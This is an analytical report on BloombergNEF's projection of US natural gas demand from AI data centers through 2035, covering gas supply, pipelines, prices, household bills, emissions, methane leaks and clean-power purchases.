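Using today's consumption also affects the ranking. Saudi Arabia's gas use grew by an average of 3.0% a year from 2015 to 2025, and Canada's by 1.8%. Another decade at those rates would take Saudi Arabia to 17.4 bcf/d and Canada to 15.3, both above 15. Data centers could then be sixth or seventh in 2035, rather than fifth, as Tom's Hardware ranks them, even if BNEF's projection is exactly right.

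### How demand in the two countries is changing

Using today's consumption for Germany and Japan has the opposite effect, because both countries may use less gas by 2035. If their combined use fell by 8% to 11%, 15 bcf/d would match it without any on-site gas.

Japan's consumption fell from 118.7 billion cubic metres in 2015 to 90.4 in 2025, an average decline of 2.7% a year. If that continued, Japan would use about 6.7 bcf/d in 2035. If Germany's consumption stayed the same, the two countries would together use about 14.2 bcf/d, or 14.7 after adjusting for energy content.

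Much of Japan's decline came from restarting nuclear reactors that had closed after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The EIA estimates that the latest restart, of a 1,356-megawatt unit at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in February 2026, could displace 62 billion cubic feet of gas imports a year, or 0.17 bcf/d. That is about 2% of Japan's gas use. Continuing the decline for another decade would take roughly twelve restarts of that size, unless renewables, coal or lower electricity demand also reduced gas use.

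The decline in Japan's gas use slowed to 0.3% in 2025, and the country's own data centers could reverse it. Japanese buyers are signing long-term LNG contracts again, according to Oman Observer's *Japan returns to long-term LNG deals on AI boom, national energy plan*. Yukio Kani, who heads JERA, Japan's largest power generator, said the company had expected electricity demand to fall until data centers began "bending that curve".

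Germany's gas consumption has no clear long-term trend. It was 77.0 billion cubic metres in 2015, rose to 91.7 in 2021, dropped to 72.8 in 2023 after Russia cut off most of its supplies, and recovered to 78.5 in 2025. The regulator's figure for 2025 is still almost 12% below the average for 2018 to 2021. BloombergNEF expects Europe's gas demand to decline gradually over the next decade as renewables expand, but gives no separate public forecast for Germany.

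The result of the comparison depends on the year chosen. In 2021, Germany and Japan together used 194.4 billion cubic metres of gas, or 18.8 bcf/d, which is more than the projected 18 bcf/d. The headline is possible partly because the two countries now use 13% less gas than they did then. The latest year with full data is still the sensible one to use. It also predates the major disruption to gas supplies that the IGU describes in 2026, which could make this year's consumption unusually low.

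### One industry and two countries

BNEF's figure covers only gas used to generate electricity for data centers, whereas Germany and Japan burn gas for many purposes. In Germany, households and businesses such as shops and offices used 40% of the gas in 2025, much of it for heating, and industrial customers used the rest. In Japan, gas generated 33% of the electricity in 2024, and factories and homes also burned gas directly.

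The comparison still shows how much gas is involved, since a cubic foot of gas is the same to a producer whether it heats a house or powers a computer. But it is a poor guide to how dependent the US would be on gas, or to how wasteful data centers are, because Germany and Japan get most of their energy from other fuels. A country that heated its homes with oil instead of gas would rank lower even if it used just as much energy.

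Germany's gas consumption falls in summer and rises sharply during the heating season, so on a cold January day the country uses much more than its annual average of 7.6 bcf/d. Data centers' gas use won't have that winter peak.

Comparing the projection with US gas use avoids most of these problems. The US used 88.4 bcf/d in 2025 according to the Energy Institute, or about 91.5 bcf/d at the typical energy content of American gas. An extra 15 bcf/d would be about a sixth of that consumption, and an extra 18 bcf/d would be about a fifth. US power plants burned roughly 36 bcf/d in 2025, so an extra 15 bcf/d would be equal to about 42% of that.

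US gas consumption rose from 743.6 billion cubic metres in 2015 to 913.4 billion in 2025. That increase of 169.8 billion cubic metres, or 16.4 bcf/d, across power plants, factories and buildings is almost exactly what Germany and Japan combined use today. BNEF projects that data centers alone will add nearly as much in the next ten years.

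## Whether the gas can be produced and delivered, and at what price

US gas producers would have to supply the new data centers while LNG exports are also growing fast. The table gives BNEF's forecast for the whole market, converted from the cubic metres reported in ServerNews. Asterisks mark figures calculated from the others.

| | Change from 2025 to 2035, bcf/d |
|---|---|
| Gas burned in power plants | +18, to 54 |
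| LNG exports | +21 |
| All other uses | +7* |
| Total demand | +46* |
| Supply that BNEF expects | +35 |
| Further supply needed | 11 |

ServerNews does not explain the 7 bcf/d. On-site power plants at data centers could account for about 3 bcf/d of it, if BNEF counts them outside the power sector. LNG plants also burn some gas to run their own equipment, and factories and pipeline exports to Mexico could account for the rest.

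BloombergNEF's website broadly supports this balance but gives no volumes. It projects that LNG plants' demand for gas will double by 2035. US LNG exports were 15 bcf/d in 2025, according to the EIA's *Domestic and International Demand Drive Natural Gas Production Growth* (2026), so an increase of 21 bcf/d would be well over double that level in total. The website's figure may be rounded, or the two forecast figures may come from different editions. Wood Mackenzie's *Defying gravity* (2026) similarly projects that power plants will burn an extra 17 bcf/d by the mid-2030s and that LNG capacity will more than double.

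The LNG forecast has firmer support than the data center forecast, which relies heavily on early-stage projects. Stockman's *Pay Baby Pay*, a report for the campaign group Oil Change International, counts 60 million tonnes a year of US export capacity already under construction and almost 90 million more that companies have recently committed to build. At full output, those plants would export about 20 bcf/d, nearly all of the increase BNEF forecasts. If data centers' gas use grew by 10 bcf/d, as the published inputs suggest, the gap would shrink from 11 bcf/d to 6.

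Meeting all of BNEF's demand would take 4.6 bcf/d of new supply every year for ten years. By coincidence, that is exactly the growth the EIA expects in 2027, from 113.0 to 117.6 bcf/d, according to Eastmoney's *EIA：2026年美国天然气需求预计923亿立方英尺/日* (2026) ("EIA: US gas demand in 2026 expected to be 92.3 bcf/d"). (Eastmoney labels the 117.6 as demand, but it must be production, because the article gives a separate demand figure for 2027.)

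US gas production would have to rise by a little over 40% over the decade. It rose by 60% between 2010 and 2019, but the shale industry was young then, and forecasters now expect slower growth. Stockman cites a Rystad Energy projection that US output will peak in 2038, 35% above its 2025 level. In most of the EIA's cases, production is 20% to 40% higher in 2050.

### Surplus now, deficit later

BloombergNEF says the US could move into a gas deficit as early as 2028, and that both US prices and the global LNG market would then have to adjust. In a forecast, a deficit means customers want more gas than producers would sell at the forecaster's assumed prices. Customers can't burn more gas than is available, so a real shortage first drains storage and then raises prices. Storage companies fill old gas fields and salt caverns in summer and empty them in winter, and this stored gas can cover a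 shortage for a season or two.

In 2027, however, production is forecast to grow by roughly 1.5 bcf/d more than domestic demand and LNG exports combined. The EIA expects domestic demand to grow by 2.1 bcf/d that year, to 94.4 bcf/d, and its October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that LNG exports will rise by about 1 bcf/d. Since January, the agency has sharply cut its forecast of the average Henry Hub price in 2027.

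| Date of the EIA's forecast | Henry Hub price in 2027, per million Btu |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Just under $4.60 |
| April 2026 | $3.59 |
| May 2026 | $3.18 |
| June 2026 | $3.46 |
| September 2026 | $3.28 |
| October 2026 | $3.16 |
| November 2026 | $2.88 |

In January, the EIA's *We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* (2026) predicted that prices would jump in 2027 because demand would outgrow supply. Rigzone's *USA EIA Lowers Henry Hub Price Forecast for 2026, 2027* (2026) gives the figures for April and May. By June, the agency expected 4.6 bcf/d more production in 2027 than it had in January, almost all of it from oil wells in the Permian Basin (Rigzone's *USA EIA Raises 2026, 2027 Henry Hub Price Forecasts* (2026)). The most recent cut to the price forecast followed a warm start to November, which left more gas in storage (Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov.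 STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026)).

In five months, the EIA changed its estimate of the following year's supply by two-fifths of the 11 bcf/d gap that BNEF projects for 2035. A supply forecast that looks eight years further ahead could easily be wrong by the whole gap, in either direction.

Low prices now could contribute to a deficit in 2028 by discouraging drilling. Appalachian producers are already relying on wells they drilled earlier but had not finished. The number of these unfinished wells has fallen below 500 for the first time since 2022. Finishing one costs less than drilling a new well, so producers can maintain output for a while without drilling many more. Once they use up this backlog, they will need prices high enough to cover drilling as well.

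### Where more gas could come from

Appalachia, the Permian and the Haynesville produce about 69% of US natural gas, according to the EIA's *U.S. natural gas production to reach record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). Production in each region would respond to a different change in the market.

Appalachia, which covers parts of Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Ohio, is the largest producing region and one of the cheapest. The main limit on its output is a shortage of pipelines to carry gas to customers elsewhere. In September, the EIA expected output there to stay flat while the other two regions grew, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Sept. STEO* (2026). When pipelines are full, a higher price at Henry Hub does little to help Appalachian producers, but a new pipeline or a large customer nearby would help them even at today's price.

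In the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, most gas comes up with oil. Producers drill for the oil, so this "associated gas" costs them almost nothing and they will sell it very cheaply. How much gas they produce depends more on the price of oil than on the price of gas. War in the Middle East has raised the EIA's estimate of the average oil price in 2026 to $96 a barrel, from $69 in 2025, which gives Permian companies a reason to drill more.

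Wood Mackenzie doubts that the Permian can keep this up. Associated gas provided about half of US supply growth over the past ten years, and the firm expects it to provide less than 20% over the next ten, as the basin matures and companies favor profit over volume. That share of the 35 bcf/d in BNEF's forecast would be less than 7 bcf/d. This looks low compared with a revision of 4.6 bcf/d in five months, but high oil prices may not last. In nearly all the long-term cases the EIA published in April, US oil production falls until the mid-2030s.

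The Haynesville, in Louisiana and East Texas, is close to the Gulf Coast's LNG plants, and companies there drill specifically for gas. Its wells cost more because they are deep and the geology is difficult. Stockman, using Rystad's data, reports that the region will provide nearly two-thirds of net US production growth by 2035. Two-thirds of BNEF's 35 bcf/d would be about 23 bcf/d, or an increase of 2.3 bcf/d each year. In February, the EIA expected the Haynesville to add 1.2 bcf/d in 2026 and 1.6 bcf/d in 2027, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA*, a summary of the agency's forecast. To reach BNEF's figure, either the Haynesville must grow considerably faster than the EIA expected for those years or other regions must contribute more than Rystad expects.

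Estimates of the price needed to bring out more gas range from $4 to $8 because some are for long-term growth and others are for a rapid response. Stockman finds that production can keep growing after 2030 only if prices exceed $4 per thousand cubic feet, or about $3.90 per million Btu, the price at which a company planning new wells can expect to cover its costs. Staines (2025), in *Data centers to lift US gas demand, but LNG looms larger*, reports analysts' estimates, given at an industry conference, of the price that would bring a rapid response. David Braziel of the consultancy RBN Energy said that at $5 or $6, any Haynesville producer with spare capacity would use it. Jack Weixel of East Daley Analytics said production would "rush in" at $7 to $8.

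Wood Mackenzie forecasts a Henry Hub price approaching $5 by 2035, after adjusting for inflation. With inflation of 2% a year, that would be about $6 in 2035 dollars. Its main argument is that companies have drilled the best sites first, so future wells will produce less, and there is no large new gas basin to replace them. The biggest improvements in well design are about a decade old. Publicly traded companies also prefer to return cash to shareholders, and they now wait for prices to rise higher and stay there longer before they invest in growth.

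The consultancy BCG (2025) is more optimistic. It notes that US gas output has grown since 2019 while the number of drilling rigs has fallen, and says North America's basins rival the Middle East's on cost and reserves. Wood Mackenzie accepts that wells are still becoming more efficient, so the two firms differ mainly on whether these gains can keep offsetting poorer rock.

Other kinds of owners may also drill sooner than listed companies would. Japanese firms including JERA and Tokyo Gas have bought into the Haynesville, and the producer EOG has agreed to supply more than 0.7 bcf/d to an LNG plant, with nearly 60% of it priced on the Asian market. A company selling at Asian prices can afford to drill when Henry Hub prices are low. Wood Mackenzie also thinks successful wells in deeper rock could add a few bcf/d, which would close much of BNEF's gap.

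### Pipelines and local shortages

A data center can run short of gas even when the country has a surplus, because a pipeline can carry only so much. In 2024, the price at Waha, a trading hub in West Texas, fell below zero on many days. Oil companies there were producing more gas than the pipelines could carry to customers elsewhere, and they paid buyers to take it so that they could keep pumping oil.

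Developers are building more pipelines out of the Permian. Blackcomb, scheduled for 2026, can carry 2.5 bcf/d to the south Texas coast, and Eiger Express, scheduled for 2028, can carry 3.7 bcf/d to the Houston area. Companies can build such lines fairly quickly in Texas because the routes stay within one state and landowners are used to pipelines.

Pipelines out of Appalachia have been much harder to build. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries up to 2 bcf/d from West Virginia to Virginia, opened in 2024, about six years late and at roughly double its original cost. The developers of the Atlantic Coast Pipeline, which would have carried 1.5 bcf/d to Virginia and North Carolina, cancelled it in 2020. An expansion of the Transco system is due to bring another 1.6 bcf/d to the Southeast from late 2027. Wood Mackenzie blames local opposition, state regulators and lawsuits for the shortage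 of new interstate lines, though it sees signs that conditions are improving.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so these pipelines matter for BNEF's forecast. A data center that averages 1 GW and runs on piston engines burns about 0.2 bcf/d, a tenth of what the Mountain Valley pipeline can carry. A pipeline that serves a few towns may have far less spare capacity than that.

Delivery also depends on the type of pipeline contract. A customer with a "firm" contract reserves space in the pipeline and can use it every day of the year. Utilities that supply homes hold much of this space. A customer with an "interruptible" contract pays less but loses its supply when firm customers need the whole pipeline, typically on the coldest days. Data centers run on those days too, so one without firm capacity needs a second fuel or a grid connection. Extreme cold can also freeze equipment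 at the wells, which cuts supply just as demand peaks.

PwC separates delivery from production and asks whether the gas network can supply data centers on time and at sufficient pressure. Gas turbines need fuel at high pressure, so a plant on a low-pressure pipeline must also install compressors. A July 2026 ServerNews article on Oracle and OpenAI's plans mentioned that data centers' growing need for gas was already running into supply limits.

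Some developers avoid the problem by building near the wells. ServerNews reports that the AI companies Poolside and CoreWeave plan a 2 GW campus in Texas that will run on Permian gas. Braziel expects existing pipelines in Texas and Louisiana to meet much of the need there, but says data centers in some other places will require new ones.

The Henry Hub benchmark is also a local price. Wood Mackenzie notes that LNG plants and other large customers have concentrated in Texas and Louisiana, so the benchmark increasingly includes the cost of bringing gas to the Gulf Coast. New pipelines could therefore lower the Henry Hub price even if the cost of wells did not fall. They would also tend to raise prices in Appalachia and West Texas by letting producers there sell to more distant buyers.

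### How the gap would close

Rising prices would close BNEF's gap of 11 bcf/d by encouraging drilling and by persuading some customers to use less.

Data centers are unlikely to be among those customers. If the gas price rose from $3.50 to $5, fuel for an efficient plant supplying an average of 1 GW would cost about $92 million more a year. That is less than 1% of what Pandey and colleagues estimate an AI data center of that size earns, so other buyers would cut their gas use first.

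LNG exporters are the largest of these. Stockman explains that a buyer of US LNG usually pays the Henry Hub price plus 15%, so a rise from $3 to $5 would raise the cost of the gas from $3.45 to $5.75. The buyer also pays a liquefaction fee, but typically owes it even after canceling a cargo, so it cancels only when the price overseas no longer covers the gas and shipping. Whether exports fall therefore depends as much on prices in Europe and Asia as on Henry Hub.

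Gas Processing News' *U.S. LNG exporters could lose out as AI gas demand booms* (2025) argued early on that AI could raise gas prices enough to undermine LNG plants. At the conference Staines covered, David Bellman of SynMax Intelligence said that a spike to $8 or $9 would quickly redirect LNG flows, and that export plants might run less than their owners expect. "We always overbuild," he said. BloombergNEF expects record growth in LNG supply to lower prices in Asia, which would make cancellations more likely. But exporters would have to give up more than half of their projected growth to close the whole gap.

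Power companies could also burn less gas by running coal plants more. At 7,500 Btu per kWh, efficient gas plants would generate roughly 555 TWh a year from 11 bcf/d. Coal plants generated about 17% of US electricity in 2025 and would have to raise their output by nearly 80% to replace that much electricity, which isn't realistic for an aging fleet. Power Magazine cites a forecast by the consultancy EVA that higher gas prices and slower coal retirements could shift only a modest amount of generation back to coal.

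Wind and solar farms could replace more. Generating 555 TWh would take about 235 GW of them, or four years of construction at the pace BNEF expects for 2026. The EIA's *Natural gas for power generation flat this summer* (2026) predicted that power plants would burn 43.7 bcf/d in the summer of 2026, the same as a year earlier, even though electricity demand would be 2% higher. Renewables would cover most of the increase. The agency still expected power plants to burn a record amount of gas in the summer of 2027. Higher gas prices would make wind and solar more competitive, as Wood Mackenzie points out, but developers would still need permits and grid connections.

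All these responses would probably happen together, so none has to account for the full 11 bcf/d. Which customers cut back matters for the data center forecast. Data centers can burn all the gas BNEF projects if LNG buyers use less. But if power companies switch to renewables, the 69% gas share would fall, though data centers may use just as much electricity.

### What higher prices would add to bills

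A plant with a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh needs 7 million Btu to generate a megawatt-hour, so the fuel costs $24.50 when gas is $3.50 per million Btu and $35 when it is $5. The difference of $10.50 per megawatt-hour is about one cent per kilowatt-hour. For a piston engine at 8,500 Btu per kWh, the difference is $12.75 per megawatt-hour.

If US power plants burned 54 bcf/d in 2035, the same price rise would add about $31 billion a year to their fuel costs. Spread evenly over all the electricity Americans are likely to use that year, the increase would be 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $60 a year for a home that uses 10,500 kWh. Data centers would use a fifth of the electricity, so other customers would pay about four-fifths of the $31 billion.

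The increase could be larger in regions with competitive power markets. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour, often a gas plant, sets the price there for every plant running. When gas prices rise, nuclear plants and wind farms earn more too, even though their own costs haven't changed. If the full $10.50 reached customers, the same home would pay about $110 more a year. In states where a utility owns the plants, regulators usually let it pass on its actual fuel costs to customers.

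Some states are writing special rates to make data centers pay for the power lines and plants they need. These rates can't shield other customers from a higher gas price, because everyone buys from the same market. A data center with its own gas plant competes for the same gas, even if it never connects to the grid. Homes that heat with gas would pay the higher price directly, and one that burns 60 million Btu a year would pay about $90 more.

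These costs are not showing up yet. The EIA expects homes that heat with gas to spend less on it this winter than last. It puts the average wholesale price of electricity at $52 per megawatt-hour in 2026, up 11%, which it attributes mainly to extreme weather. Cheap gas nearby does not guarantee cheap power. Prices are set to rise by 41% in PJM, which has the most data centers and lies partly over the Appalachian gas fields.

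Stockman finds that all customer groups paid more when wholesale gas prices rose in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and that households typically pay the highest rates. Household gas costs have risen by almost 40% since 2019. Stockman is more cautious about electricity bills, which extreme weather and infrastructure spending have also pushed up. The American Energy Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for fossil fuels, denies that data centers are the main cause of higher electricity rates, citing Texas and Virginia. The group may well be right about recent bills, but most of the gas demand projected by BNEF is still to come.

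### Exports or data centers

Oil Change International blames LNG exports more than data centers for the coming rise in gas prices. Stockman argues that the Trump administration's support for exports is pushing demand beyond what the Permian and Appalachia can supply cheaply, so more expensive gas from the Haynesville sets the price. On this forecast, the average price from 2026 to 2040 could be 80% higher than in the past decade, and by the late 2030s the price could be double the 2020 to 2025 average. These prices seem to include future inflation, which would account for part of the doubling.

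The analysts Staines quotes agree about exports. Braziel called LNG the biggest development "by a long shot" and expected data centers to add only about 1.2 bcf/d in Texas and Louisiana over five years. But Braziel said this in November 2025, before BNEF more than doubled its projection. Stockman also uses a low figure for data centers, an increase of about 17% in the gas burned for power by the mid-2030s, or roughly 6 bcf/d, compared with BNEF's 15 bcf/d. Exports would grow 3.5 times as much as data centers' gas use on Stockman's figure, but only 1.4 times as much on BNEF's.

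The industry says the US has enough gas for both. Godsil (2026), writing for the industry campaign Energy In Depth, says the country's abundant supply can power data centers for decades. This doesn't address Stockman's concern about the cost of the next well, because plentiful gas can still be expensive to extract.

Recent prices are better evidence for the industry's case. The EIA expects LNG exports to rise from 15 to 18 bcf/d in 2026 with almost no change in the Henry Hub price, and to rise again in 2027 while the price falls. Producers have so far kept up with exports. Stockman replies that today's stable prices don't show where prices are headed, because many of the new export plants haven't opened.

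BNEF's forecast shortfall in 2035 depends on growth in both LNG and data center demand. Without the 21 bcf/d of LNG growth, expected supply would exceed demand by 10 bcf/d, and without the 15 bcf/d for data centers, it would exceed demand by 4 bcf/d.

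## Emissions from burning the gas

Burning natural gas releases 52.91 kg of carbon dioxide (CO2) per million Btu, according to the EIA's *Carbon Dioxide Emissions Coefficients* (2024). A year's supply of typical US gas at 15 bcf/d contains about 5.7 quadrillion Btu, so burning it would release about 300 million tonnes of CO2. At 18 bcf/d, the annual total would be about 360 million tonnes.

US power plants emitted 1,485 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, according to the EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026). Burning the extra gas would add emissions equal to 20% or 24% of that total. If gas use grew by only 10 bcf/d, as the published inputs suggest, it would add about 200 million tonnes, or 13%.

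National emissions may rise by less than this, or even fall, because other power plants will change too. Carter and colleagues modeled the whole grid and found that raising data centers' share of generation in 2035 from 12% to 18% increased power-sector emissions by 6% to 13%, or roughly 60 to 150 million tonnes. Emissions would still be 6% to 22% below their 2024 level, largely because clean power keeps getting cheaper. BNEF forecasts a larger increase in data center demand, which implies a larger effect on emissions.

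### Estimates for proposed on-site plants

In August 2026, Bloomberg News estimated that 99 proposed on-site gas plants on BNEF's list, with a total capacity of 126 GW, would emit 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year, according to Fortune's version of the story. The journalists assumed that the plants would run at 60% of capacity, the industry average, and burn gas at the rate of a typical simple-cycle generator. If the plants ran at full capacity all year, they would emit about 530 million tonnes.

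The estimate assumes a type of plant that is reasonable while combined-cycle turbines are hard to get. It implies a heat rate of about 9,100 Btu per kWh. Efficient combined-cycle plants would emit almost 30% less for the same electricity.

The 318 million tonnes covers every plant on the list, including some that Fortune notes are phantom projects or long shots. If developers built only the 48 GW that BNEF thinks they need by 2035, emissions at the same rate would be about 120 million tonnes. Adding the 318 million tonnes to the 360 million calculated above would count some emissions twice, because the 18 bcf/d already includes the on-site plants in BNEF's gas forecast. Those plants account for 60 to 70 million of the 360 million tonnes.

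Estimates for the proposed plants differ mainly in how many hours they assume the plants will run.

| Source | Capacity | Emissions, million tonnes a year | Million tonnes per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Integrity Project, July | 143 GW | about 600 | 4.2 |
| Fortune, August, at 60% of capacity | 126 GW | 318 | 2.5 |
| Fortune, August, at full capacity | 126 GW | about 530 | 4.2 |
| BloombergNEF, November | 165 GW | 345 | 2.1 |

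The first row comes from the Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026), which gives 662 million US tons for 74 plants. Its emissions per gigawatt match Bloomberg's for plants that run constantly, so the group seems to have assumed the same. Air permits usually assume this too, to state the most a plant could release. eNCA's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* reports more than 200 million tonnes even under very conservative assumptions.

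In a November report for Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of Bloomberg's founder, BloombergNEF estimates emissions of 345 million tonnes a year if developers build and run every announced on-site plant in the US. The report also gives a much smaller figure, 10% of the power sector's 2025 total, or about 150 million tonnes. The two figures are consistent if the smaller one is a net increase, after subtracting about 195 million tonnes for the grid power that the plants would replace.

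On that reading, on-site power emits about 75% more than the grid power it replaces. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather independently reached a similar result. In *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (2026), he estimates that piston engines emit about 740 kg of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour and simple-cycle turbines about 705, including methane leaks. Those figures are 63% to 80% above the averages for the US, Texas and PJM grids. On-site combined-cycle plants and fuel cells emit only 7% to 10% more than the US grid average.

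Newsroom America notes that nuclear plants and renewables generate about 40% of US electricity, which lowers the grid's average emissions. But new demand draws mostly on gas plants, so the average understates the emissions from meeting that demand through the grid. A new combined-cycle plant is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Hausfather finds that engines and turbines emit 55% to 64% more than such a plant would, though about as much as the local grid, which gets nearly 60% of its power from coal.

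BNEF considers the risk of lock-in more important than the immediate increase in emissions. Grid power should get cleaner as utilities add renewables, while a gas engine bought in 2027 will emit about as much per kilowatt-hour in 2037 as it did when new.

### Methane leaks

Natural gas is mostly methane, and some escapes from wells, compressors and pipelines before it reaches a power plant. Methane stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade, but per tonne it causes roughly 80 times as much warming as CO2 over 20 years, according to International Business Times UK, and about 30 times as much over 100 years.

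The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has traditionally estimated that about 1% of gas production escapes, according to Gas Outlook. That estimate relies on expected leak rates for each type of equipment, and researchers who measure the air usually find more leakage.

For *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (2026), MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues flew a sensor over 12 basins and found that 1.6% of the gas escaped. The areas they measured account for 70% of US onshore oil and gas production. Loss rates exceeded 7% in the Uinta and Piceance basins, which produce less and may have older equipment. Each flight lasted about two hours, in daylight, so they could have missed changes over a day or a season. In the Permian, for example, *Seasonality and Declining Intensity of Methane Emissions from the Permian* (2025) finds that emissions are about 50%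 higher in winter than in summer.

At a leak rate of 1.6%, producers supplying 15 bcf/d would lose about 0.24 bcf/d, or 1.7 million tonnes of methane a year. Over 20 years, one year's leaks would cause as much warming as 135 million tonnes of CO2, adding 45% to the warming from burning that year's gas. Over 100 years, they would add 17%. The table shows the same calculation for a lower and a higher leak rate.

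| Leak rate | Methane, million tonnes a year | CO2 equivalent over 20 years, million tonnes | CO2 equivalent over 100 years, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.6 | 50 | 19 |
| 1.6% | 1.7 | 135 | 50 |
| 2.3% | 2.4 | 195 | 75 |

The lowest leak rate is a satellite measurement for Appalachia, reported in Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. The highest is the national average that Hausfather uses, which comes from research published in 2018. The rate for data centers depends on where producers get the extra gas, and a shortage of pipelines limits how much more Appalachia can sell.

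The Permian leaks more. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) used the same satellite to estimate the basin's emissions at 408 tonnes of methane an hour. Companies there drill mainly for oil, so it would be unfair to attribute all of those emissions to gas customers. On the New Mexico side of the basin, the leak rate fell from 4.5% to 2.1%, close to the state's target of less than 2% by 2026. However, the Trump administration has delayed and repealed federal methane rules, according to Inside Climate News.

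Piston engines also emit methane, because some of their fuel passes through unburned. Hausfather uses an EPA factor of about 2.8% of fuel for the common lean-burn type. An engine can therefore release more methane than the wells and pipelines that supply it, and estimates based only on CO2 leave this out.

### Nitrogen oxides and health

The flame in a turbine or engine is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. In sunlight, these gases help form ozone, which inflames the lungs and can trigger asthma attacks. They also react in the air to form fine particles, and gas plants emit some fine particles directly. The smallest particles can pass from the lungs into the blood, and long-term exposure raises the risk of heart disease and early death.

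Emissions depend heavily on the equipment. A gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines with modern low-emission burners would emit roughly 1,200 tonnes of nitrogen oxides running constantly for a year. Adding a catalyst, which uses ammonia to turn the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, could cut that to less than 300 tonnes. xAI's unpermitted turbines in Memphis could reportedly emit 1,200 tonnes or more with only about half a gigawatt of capacity.

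An analysis of how Texas data centers will get their power projected that nitrogen oxide emissions could rise 136% by 2031, according to EconoTimes. Unlike the harm from CO2, the harm to health from nitrogen oxides would depend on where the plants are as well as how much they emit. A large plant in the West Texas desert may harm fewer people than a small one near homes in Memphis.

### Gas in place of coal

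Supporters of gas point out that it is cleaner than coal. Coal releases 95.99 kg of CO2 per million Btu, 81% more than gas, and coal plants also need more fuel per kilowatt-hour. US coal plants emitted about a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour in 2025, while an efficient combined-cycle gas plant emits about 0.37 tonnes. Replacing coal power with power from such a plant cuts CO2 emissions by more than 60%, though methane leaks reduce the climate benefit.

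The switch from coal to gas, with help from wind and solar, has already cut US power emissions substantially. Emissions from US coal plants fell 61% between 2005 and 2025, which drove a 36% drop for the whole power sector, according to E&E News' *Coal is booming. Here's what it means for climate pollution*.

The switch from coal to gas reversed in 2025. Coal generation rose 13%, gas generation fell 4%, and power-sector emissions rose by 58 million tonnes. The EIA lists data centers, factories and a hot summer among the causes of higher demand. Truthdig's *Data Centers Are Slowing America's Shift Away From Coal* reports that utilities in Virginia almost doubled their coal generation to serve data centers. But the EIA expects the reversal to be short. It forecasts that CO2 from coal across the economy will fall by 110 million tonnes between 2025 and 2027, while CO2 from gas rises by 46 million.

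Burning gas reduces emissions only when it replaces coal, and most of the gas in BNEF's projection would serve new demand. To cancel out 300 million tonnes of emissions, utilities would also have to replace about 60% of today's coal generation with gas. That would take more than 8 bcf/d on top of the projected 15 bcf/d, but BNEF expects gas use by all US power plants to grow by only 18 bcf/d. That would leave little gas for replacing coal, so wind and solar would have to replace most of the coal.

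Haley and Walter make a better argument for new gas plants in *U.S. Data Center Emissions Through 2040*, an analysis of 100 scenarios by the consultancy Evolved Energy Research. Coal disappears in all 20 of the lowest-emission scenarios, partly because developers build about 89 GW of new gas capacity. To reach low emissions without new gas, the US would need 935 GW of renewables by 2040 and 194 GW of low-carbon plants that can run at any hour. But Haley and Walter expect data center emissions to rise by 50% to 110% in the next four years, because demand is growing faster than clean supply and existing fossil plants will run more.

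### Carbon capture

A gas plant can pass its exhaust through a solvent that absorbs CO2, then heat the solvent to release the CO2 and pump it underground. Such systems usually aim to capture about 90% of the CO2. If every plant in BNEF's projection had such a system, the 300 million tonnes would fall to little more than 30 million. The equipment uses a lot of energy, so the plants would burn over 10% more gas to produce the same electricity, which would also increase methane leaks upstream.

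Power plants have captured very little of their CO2 so far. The largest US capture project, Petra Nova, is at a coal plant in Texas and can capture about 1.4 million tonnes a year. Capturing 90% of 300 million tonnes a year would take more than 190 projects of that size. Gas exhaust contains less CO2 than coal exhaust, which makes capture harder.

Carbon capture suits large combined-cycle plants that will run for decades, but is poorly suited to hundreds of small engines that a developer may want to remove after five years. Carter and colleagues think technology companies' investments in capture and other new technologies could matter for the whole power system, but probably not until later.

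### Technology companies' clean power purchases

Charley Daitch, chief executive of the data center developer Rowan Digital Infrastructure, told S&P Global that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have goals for 100% renewable power and net-zero carbon emissions. To meet such goals, a company typically signs a long-term contract with a wind or solar farm, which helps the farm's developer get a loan to build it.

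US companies of all kinds bought about 130 GW of clean power between 2014 and 2025, according to an industry count that Carter and colleagues cite. That capacity supplies at least 4% of US electricity, or about 170 TWh a year. To match the roughly 800 TWh that BNEF forecasts data centers will add to annual demand by 2035, technology companies would have to buy clean power several times faster than all US companies have so far. Some of the wind and solar farms they pay for would have been built anyway, and in those cases the purchase reduces the company's reported emissions more than it reduces actual emissions.

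Amazon and Microsoft are backing two large gas plants in West Texas, though both companies say their climate goals haven't changed. Fortune reports that the plants could generate more than 10 GW and emit up to 45 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, almost half as much as Washington state, where both companies are based. Amazon is considering solar panels and batteries for its site. According to BloombergNEF, renewables have so far played an "extremely limited role" in on-site power because they need more land and can't run on demand.

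Governments and companies are still making new promises, such as the clean AI pledge unveiled at the UN climate talks in November 2026. The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026) describes the pledge and a Harvard study, which found that the 400 largest US data centers emitted more greenhouse gas in a year than Denmark, even before the AI boom took off.

The hyperscalers' pledges may also cover only part of the growth. In BNEF's forecast, other developers own about 70% of US data center capacity in 2035. Many of these developers will lease space to the hyperscalers, who could buy clean power to cover what they use there, but the developers' other customers may have no climate goals.

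## Other forecasts and what could move the figure

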